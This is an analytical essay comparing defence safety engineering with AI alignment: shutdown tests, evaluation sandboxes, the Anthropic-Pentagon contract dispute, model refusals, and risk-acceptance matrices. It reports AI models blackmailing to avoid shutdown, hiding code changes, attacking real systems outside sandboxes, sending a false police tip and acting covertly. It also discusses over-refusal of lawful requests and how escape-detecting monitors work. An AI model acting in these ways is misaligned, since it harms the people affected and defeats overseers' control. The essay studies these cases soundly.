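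This weakens the case that the models were trying to preserve themselves. They may have been trying to finish the problems, although the program in the mine-hunting example also disabled its button because it was pursuing its task. For an engineer, the sensitivity to wording is itself a problem, because an emergency stop on a factory machine works even if the manual is badly written.

The blackmail experiments, in which a model at a simulated company learned that it might be shut down, raised similar questions. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and other insider-style misconduct in up to 96 per cent of tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said its newer models no longer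 showed it. If this explanation is right, the model was repeating a pattern from stories, but a threat to expose an executive's affair would have been no less harmful for that reason.

The improvement is encouraging, but the original scenario is now famous, and a model may behave well in it because it recognises the test. In July 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up with less dramatic cases, including agents that altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript. Some disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model. These cases are closer to what might happen in a maintenance office, but they show only that such behaviour can occur, not how common it is.

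### The colonel's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

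The story spread worldwide as a report of a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is still useful for comparing how the two traditions would approach the problem, though it is not evidence of how any drone behaves.

An alignment researcher would recognise both specification gaming and the argument about shutdown in the drone case. The drone scored points for destroying missiles, so the operator's refusals lowered its expected score. Penalising one way of stopping the refusals left the others available, just as an engineer's list of objects a robot arm must avoid will leave some out.

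A weapons engineer would probably first ask why the drone could fire without permission. If the weapon stays locked until it receives a valid order to fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would not unlock it. Neither attack would improve the drone's score, so the engineer would have solved the problem without changing how the drone is scored.

This deals well with the problem as Hamilton described it. But the drone would still score more if the operator approved more targets, and the operator decides partly from the drone's reports. If the drone had learned to make doubtful targets look convincing, it would get permission even with the lock working perfectly. The engineer would then need a second source of information about the targets, and the researcher would want to know what the drone had learned to do with its reports.

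### Safety on a test range

Test ranges have to control machines that haven't yet been proven reliable. Before launching a new missile, the staff clear people from the area where it or its debris could fall. The missile carries a *flight termination system*, which can destroy it or end its powered flight if it strays. On a traditional range, a safety officer independent of the missile project gives the command to use it. The command doesn't pass through the missile's guidance computer, so it can work even if that computer has failed.

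American rules for commercial launches require the most demanding of these systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Proving this through trials alone would take 2,995 terminations without a failure, so engineers rely mainly on analysis, component tests and duplicate parts. If two independent sets of equipment each fail three times in a hundred, both will fail about nine times in 10,000, which meets the target.

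Even a working termination system can be too slow. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in April 2023, the charges fired but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. Nobody was hurt, largely because the public was well away from its path. Clearing the area under the flight path protects people when the termination system does not, and AI laboratories have found this the hardest part of range safety to copy.

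### Laboratory tests that reached real computers

An AI laboratory's closest equivalent to a cleared range is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment in which a model can attack imitation targets. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself, where a nuclear engineer would have wanted several independent barriers.

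The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think the targets were imaginary. In September, Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a record of one incident to add stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely, so the misleading instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. But the problem was not resistance to shutdown, since the models never tried to hide what they had done, kept to the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop.

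In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Models had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on access to data. The company judged the impact minimal.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The model should not have invented a tip, but the test plan also let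 it act on pages that nobody had checked. The testers were responsible for that, just as missile testers are responsible for clearing the range before they fire.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In August it had already introduced something close to run-time assurance. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated and that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

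The classifier's task is harder than a ground-collision monitor's because it must use a model's behaviour to recognise an attempted escape, and behaviour is much less definite than height. Unlike an autopilot, a model may also learn to avoid detection if it earns more reward during training whenever the classifier misses something. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive.

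### How fast OpenAI can halt a model

OpenAI introduced a stopping rule in August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. A range safety officer would also treat doubt as a reason to stop.

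On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. The pause ended on 1 October.

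OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system the company has since built. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself breaks down. The locked weapon in the drone example works on the same principle, since a failure leaves the machine unable to act.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model. If the August limits still apply, the alert and investigation before that decision could take an hour. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour, so most of the danger lies in the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools and has concluded that isolated environments alone could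 not contain highly capable models.

An AI laboratory loses money and time when it pauses a training run, but it can nearly always do so safely, whereas an aircraft cannot safely be shut down in flight. Pausing is no longer reliably safe once an armed force depends on the model. If an air defence unit uses it to sort radar tracks during an attack, halting it could be as dangerous as leaving it on, and the company that can halt it may not be the party that should decide.

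## Whose intentions a military AI should follow

Most definitions of alignment refer to what a system's "designers or users" intend. Designers and users rarely disagree about how a chatbot should plan a holiday. A military model is designed by a company and used by members of the armed forces, who also answer to the law and to a public that may dislike what the law permits.

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy tanks crossing a river before dawn and orders the destruction of a bridge. A staff officer asks a language model to draft the plan. The "intended" behaviour could come from any of these:

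- *The developer's policy* is what the company that built the model allows. It might forbid using the model to choose targets without human review.
- *The commander's intent* is the purpose of the order, which is to keep the tanks on the far bank. If the tanks have moved to a ford, a plan to blow up the bridge obeys the order and misses the point.
- *The law of armed conflict* permits an attack on a bridge the tanks would use, unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Refugees on the bridge could make the attack unlawful.
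- *The values of people at large* may be stricter. Many people would object to destroying the only road to a hospital, even if the lawyers had approved it.

### The military answer

Commander's intent, a formal term in American military doctrine, is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome. Subordinates rely on it when their detailed orders no longer fit the situation. For example, soldiers sent to stop tanks at one crossing should go to the ford if they find the tanks there instead. An alignment researcher would recognise this as a remedy for specification gaming, because it explains the purpose of the order. But it works partly because officers share years of training, so a commander doesn't need to add that shelling refugees is an unacceptable way to block a road. A model would need to have learned that already.

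*Rules of engagement* are orders about when and how troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for example by banning strikes within 500 metres of a hospital. Military lawyers review a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it, and they advise commanders on particular attacks. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but a court can convict them for carrying out an order that any sensible person would know was unlawful.

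The law outranks the rules of engagement, which outrank the commander's purpose. Other people turn all three into requirements before a weapon reaches the testers. Testers check whether the weapon stays inside the area its commander sets, but rarely ask whether the commander should have chosen that area.

This division of labour makes sense for a product with no policy of its own. The maker of a demolition charge may specify the temperatures at which it works, but doesn't expect to help choose which bridge the army blows up. The chain of command has no place for a developer's policy, so the developer can apply it only through the contract or the model's training.

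### The laboratories' answer

A model aligned in the narrow sense would help attack a bridge even if the attack were unlawful. A model aligned in the broad sense might refuse, but in practice the developer chooses the values it acts on.

Documents that set out how a model should behave deal with this by ranking authorities. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of those who build products on the model, then those of users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users. It also puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. Anthropic wrote the constitution for general-access models and noted that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

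These rankings produce odd results in a headquarters. If a defence contractor sets up the planning tool, the contractor outranks everyone who types into it, and a general has the same standing as a corporal. The contractor could correct this by describing the chain of command in its instructions to the model, though the developer's rules would still come first.

### Two attempts at measurement

DARPA has tried to quantify some of these ideas. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, concerns decisions on which skilled people disagree, such as which of two casualties a lone medic should treat first. Researchers identify attributes that affect such decisions, measure them in trusted human decision-makers, and score how closely an algorithm matches a given person. In the planned evaluation, triage professionals would review decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm had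 made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust.

*Language Models Are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), by Brian Hu and colleagues, used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and *moral desert*, the idea that a casualty's own conduct should affect who gets treated first. It found that describing an attribute in the prompt could shift the choices of several open models towards it. Those models are now old, and choosing between written options is much easier than treating the wounded.

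The approach suits problems without an agreed answer, which ordinary testing handles badly. Suppose two good surgeons agree on 70 per cent of two-way choices. A system that copied one of them perfectly would match the other only 70 per cent of the time, and no system could average more than 85 per cent against both. A tester who counted every mismatch with either surgeon as an error would fail a perfect copy of one. But a system that matches one surgeon also copies that surgeon's prejudices, and its score does not show whether the surgeon's choices were lawful or acceptable to the public.

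The other programme deals with weapons. Its call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. Contractors break the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI into measurable behaviours, then test existing algorithms in simulated scenes. DARPA treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. An advisory group on ethics, law and society contributes views from outside military values.

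DARPA planned to judge the benchmarks on three qualities. *Coverage* is the share of situations and algorithms that a benchmark can score. *Repeatability* concerns how much the score changes after a slight change to the scenario. *Compactness* is how few measurements the benchmark needs to keep 90 per cent of its coverage. For example, if a benchmark could score 160 of 200 cases, a compact version would have to score at least 144.

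None of these qualities shows that a score is right. A benchmark that gave every weapon full marks would have complete coverage, perfect repeatability and only one number to report. Checking whether the scores mean anything depends on the government's evaluators and the advisory group, who compare them with human judgement. Ethics is also hard to divide into parts. The solicitation's table of examples puts the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under "reliable", but the Pentagon's own principles put it under "governable".

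In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts for a programme due to last 24 months (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA's published descriptions cover how it will judge the benchmarks but include no scores for any weapon.

### Two restrictions in Anthropic's contract

While DARPA was studying how to measure a commander's intent, the Pentagon was arguing with a supplier over whether a developer's policy should count at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

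American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

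In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a term that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made compulsory for AI contracts in January. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A defence tester would recognise this as a manufacturer stating its product's operating envelope. On surveillance, Amodei mainly argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Testing the model could not settle this claim, because it concerns values and gaps in the law.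 In its public statement of 26 February, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but Amodei wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The Pentagon's argument was about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If both sides were sincere, they disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about what Claude would do. Fortune (2026) noted that they might also have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) complained of grey areas and said it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or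 have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best evidence for this is a court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer under attack could reasonably think that having to call a supplier for an exception gave the supplier a veto.

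### What the government did

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws.

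In his memorandum justifying the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

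Evidence in the California case undermined the fear of sabotage. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The company had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

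### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

Yet OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes". Under the contract, the Pentagon will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is weaker than a ban, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, but the published passage gives a version date only for the directive. Three days after the agreement, the parties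 added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI relies more on how its models are deployed. They run only in the cloud, behind filters that the company controls and can update, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone that has lost its datalink would, but one with a working link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the filters and staff matter more than where the model runs.

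OpenAI thus kept more practical power to block a military request than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, so the ability to interfere is unlikely to have been the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI accepted the government's standard for what was allowed, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions of its own.

### Two rulings on two laws

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view from Lin on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, and said it did not disagree with her reading of the narrower definition. The majority said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so even a company with good motives can create a risk by manipulating a product so that it will not perform some function.

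The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training. The Pentagon would need new versions, and each could come with new limits. This fairly describes how a developer's policy gets into a model, but it applies to every company that trains a model to refuse anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which is equally true of competitors' models. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

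The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December 2026, one designation was void and the other was in force.

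### Asking an honest model to deceive

The dispute concerned a contract, but developers also train limits into models, and these limits can conflict with military work. Suppose the commander at the river wants to divert the enemy's attention, and the staff officer asks a model to write radio messages from a nonexistent division. The law permits this as a *ruse*, just as it permits decoys and camouflage.

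Training a model to be honest need not make it refuse to help an officer deceive an enemy. The model is not lying to the officer, just as it is not lying to a novelist who asks for a villain's speech. Under Anthropic's constitution, the honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, while whether it should help with other people's deceptions depends on the harm they might do. The case is harder if the model operates the radio itself and an enemy signaller asks who is speaking. It then has to deceive someone directly, and a model with a general habit of honesty may do so unconvincingly or stop.

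The officer might also ask for messages from an imaginary medical convoy, to draw enemy soldiers into an ambush. The wording might be nearly identical, and it would serve the same commander's purpose. But pretending to have protected medical status in order to kill is *perfidy*, which the law forbids, partly because soldiers fooled this way may fire on the next real ambulance. A model that is useful for deception planning has to accept the earlier request, but accepting this one would help commit a war crime. The developer's general training in honesty and harmlessness does not teach the model to distinguish the two, so someone has to teach it the law of armed conflict and test whether it has learned it.

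The use of force raises the same difficulty. A model that has learned to avoid helping anyone kill will treat the lawful attack on the bridge much like a murder, unless its developer has taught it how the two differ.

### Refusal as a defect

Whatever the Pentagon thinks of Anthropic, it has a reason to object to refusals, because officers have to know beforehand what their equipment will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, presumably because legitimate questions about disease can resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but there may not be time for such a fix during a war. An enemy who learned which words make a model refuse could also plant them in documents for it to read.

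Another argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a government, and a court can examine a soldier's reasons for disobeying. But voters and courts can do little about a rule that a company trained into a model, particularly if nobody outside the company knows about it.

### Refusal as a safeguard

The other side can point out that armies already depend on refusals. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers to stop the killing. A government that wanted to watch millions of its own citizens once needed thousands of people to do it, and any of them might have objected. If models do the work and never refuse, that check disappears. Limiting models to lawful uses does not always give enough protection either. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), argued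 that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance.

The rarer unlawful requests are, the more often a refusal will be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 10 are unlawful. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful requests and 2 per cent of the lawful ones, it stops 9 unlawful requests and about 200 lawful ones. If military lawyers would have caught eight of the ten anyway, the model stops about two that they would have missed. Preventing two war crimes is well worth 200 hours of extra work, if each wrongful refusal takes an officer an hour to resolve. But if a missile is on its way, even one wrongful refusal may do more harm than the model prevents.

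The reason a model refuses matters as much as how often it refuses. If a developer says its model is not reliable enough for a task, testers can check that claim, and the restriction can be lifted once the model passes. A model that refuses to help with perfidy is doing what doctrine already expects of a soldier. The hard cases are those in which the law permits something and the company objects on principle. Thompson followed his own conscience, but a model's refusals follow a policy that its developer chose. The case for letting that policy bind an elected government is weaker than the case for letting a pilot disobey. The developer's case is strongest where the law has fallen behind the technology, as Anthropic argued about surveillance. Even then, a restriction in a contract is better than one hidden in training, because the buyer can read it and go elsewhere.

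Military buyers can at least require a model to announce every refusal and never secretly weaken its work. If the model declines to plan an ambush and says why, the officer can consult a lawyer or do the work by hand. If it quietly produces a bad plan, the officer may not find out until the ambush fails. Testers could check for this with a mix of lawful and unlawful requests, but they would need military lawyers to classify them.

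## How much risk is acceptable and who decides

However carefully a military buyer tests a system and limits its use, some risk remains, and someone has to accept it before the system enters service. American defence rules specify which official must do so. AI laboratories mostly make the decision themselves, under frameworks that seldom state what probability of harm is acceptable.

### The least a buyer will take

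The Pentagon has traditionally set two values for an important measure of performance. The *threshold* is the least it will accept. The *objective*, under a definition the Department of Defense has used, is the goal beyond which further gains are not worth more spending. A navy buying a mine-hunting vehicle might set a threshold of 90 per cent of mines found and an objective of 95 per cent. It would accept a vehicle that found 97 per cent but wouldn't pay extra for it.

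Missing a threshold does not automatically end a programme. According to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a system that misses the threshold for a critical attribute loses the formal approval of that requirement, and officials may reassess the programme or change production. They could still accept 88 per cent, for instance because divers find fewer. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, the Pentagon replaced the requirements process containing these rules in January 2026. Newer programmes may therefore handle a missed threshold differently.

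### One hazard through the matrix

The Department of Defense assesses the risk of harm to people through a separate procedure, set out in its standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, then look up the risk in a matrix. The most severe category, catastrophic, starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million. The numbers in the left-hand column come from an appendix and are guidance only.

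| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

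The underwater mine-hunter might surface beneath a small boat and kill someone. Suppose engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 200 over a vehicle's working life. A death is classed as catastrophic and that probability as occasional, which together make the risk high. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), no one may be exposed to a high risk until the navy's top acquisition official accepts it.

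The engineers then add an upward-facing sonar, and their estimate falls to 1 in 2,000. The probability now counts as remote and the risk as serious, so a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept it. A user representative must formally agree to any serious or high risk. The vehicle's programme manager can accept only medium and low risks. To bring the risk down to medium, the engineers would have to make the accident another 500 times less likely.

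The answer also depends on what the engineers count. The standard lets them measure probability over the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours or some other exposure. If each vehicle surfaces 1,000 times in its life, the same hazard can land on three different desks:

| Exposure | Probability of a death | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surfacing | 1 in 2 million | Medium | Programme manager |
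| One vehicle's life | 1 in 2,000 | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| The lives of 100 vehicles | About 1 in 20 | High | Top acquisition official |

A programme manager who wanted to avoid asking a superior would have an obvious reason to prefer the first row.

The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Its numbers mainly determine how senior the official who accepts a risk must be, which at least makes it harder for a junior official to accept a large risk quietly.

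The edition in force is still 882E, as amended by Change 1, which GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as the most current. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link Change 1 to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, so the standard now has some bearing on civilians living near a target. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it as 882F, adopting a civilian standard or cancelling it.

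Local rules can change the risk labels. A U.S. Air Force supplement from May 2026 applies the standard at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a group of test facilities. It relabels the standard's "serious" risks as "medium". The complex's commander can accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside, but must tell higher safety offices within five working days. Whenever the system changes, staff must reassess the risk and someone must accept it again. An AI system updated monthly would therefore need its risk reassessed and accepted every month.

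### Integrity levels and the British rule

Other industries often begin with the accident rate they will tolerate and work out how reliable the protection must be. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once a year without protection, and a regulator will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. This requirement puts the valve in safety integrity level 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

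Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't measure its failure rate the way they measure how often valves stick. Khlaaf explains that software developers meet higher integrity levels by using more rigorous methods to write and check the program. A level 3 rating for software is therefore mostly evidence about how people built it. The failure rate is an inference from that evidence, and safety engineers have argued about this inference for years.

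Britain also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The person responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Take the mine-hunter with its 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, and suppose, with invented figures, that preventing a death is worth £2 million:

- A £1,000 siren would halve the risk, preventing one death for every 4,000 vehicles. That comes to £4 million per death, twice the benefit. The navy would probably have to fit it.
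- A second sonar for £250,000 would then remove nine tenths of the remaining risk. That comes to about £1.1 billion per death, more than 500 times the benefit. The navy could leave it out.

Under the American standard, too, engineers must minimise risk, but an official can agree to leave out the siren if he or she judges the risk without it acceptable, even if that risk is serious. A British risk owner would have to explain why the siren was missing.

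Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP as a way to handle AI catastrophes. They point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity, and therefore the risk, would look infinite. Under ALARP, the developer could still deploy the model once further precautions became grossly disproportionate.

If the harm is infinite, any precaution that makes it slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no cost is disproportionate under ALARP. To limit the precautions required, someone must put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide what chance of it is tolerable. ALARP is still useful for cheap precautions. For example, a laboratory that leaves a test environment connected to the internet has no good argument that disconnecting it would be disproportionately costly.

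### Starr on who should set the limit

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued that technical experts should not decide how safe is safe enough. They can estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but whether the electricity is worth those deaths depends on people's values. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators should weigh those values. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr saw leaving such decisions to experts as a sign of an autocratic society.

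Values affect the decision even when everyone agrees on the figures. On one scale Starr described, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. A government that only adds up lost days would treat them as equal. Starr thought that democracies mix the two ways of counting, while autocracies and armed forces lean towards adding up the days.

Starr also proposed numbers for nuclear power. Nobody's yearly risk of death from it should exceed about 1 in 10,000, and designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. In a country of 300 million people, the upper limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the design target three. (Khlaaf and Myers West also give the target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, which would be 30 deaths, so one of the two figures is out by a factor of ten.)

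Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr's argument against AI laboratories, which they accuse of deciding for themselves how much risk the public faces. The argument also partly applies to the Pentagon. Its officials answer to an elected government, but the public had little part in creating the risk matrix they use. According to a 2005 presentation to NDIA, a committee chose the numbers. It took the figure of one in a million from the munitions field, partly because it seemed unapproachable, and jumped straight to it from one in a thousand because the table had too few rows for smaller steps.

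### Safeguards triggered by ability

The laboratories' frameworks are based on what a model can do. A developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets one or more levels for each. It tests new models for these abilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches a level. Feakins and colleagues see Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as possible counterparts to integrity levels.

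Integrity levels and capability levels have only a limited resemblance, because an integrity level specifies how often the protection may fail, while a capability level describes the danger the protection must handle. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. This is strong evidence of ability, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often someone will get past the safeguards and use the models against a hospital.

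Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a judgement about harm. But when the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 very low, it did not say whether that meant one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Under the Pentagon's matrix, the first would be a serious risk and the second a medium one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, so it now relies more on its own judgement of each report.

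The laboratories can fairly reply that they can measure a model's skill at hacking now, whereas a probability of catastrophe would be largely a guess, and that a precise number may mislead people more than the words "very low". Using capability levels also lets staff act before anyone has been hurt. But this doesn't resolve Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that no public body has set the target the safeguards must meet.

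### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

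They suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight words. If it gives one correct word a probability of 1 in 2 and the next 1 in 8, the geometric mean is 1 in 4 and the perplexity is 4. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that no laboratory could go below without showing its safeguards.

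Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan added that using it as the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

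That last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning is also the training method most closely linked to reward hacking and evaluation awareness. A limit on perplexity might slow one kind of progress and encourage a riskier one. A better metric could fix this, but it would still measure ability, so the laboratories would still need to decide what probability of harm is acceptable. An agreement among laboratories would also leave that decision with technologists, unless governments joined it.

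### Scheming in the matrix

Suppose an agency wants to give a model access to its email and software, and a safety engineer adds scheming to the hazard log. The engineer can easily rate the severity as catastrophic, because a model with that access could plausibly cause a death or a $10 million loss. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so one death and a million deaths get the same rating.

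The engineer then needs a probability, and could use the rate at which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in tests after being trained not to, which was 0.4 per cent. That rate would count as occasional and make the risk high, but it comes from contrived tests of an old model, and most covert actions would not kill anyone.

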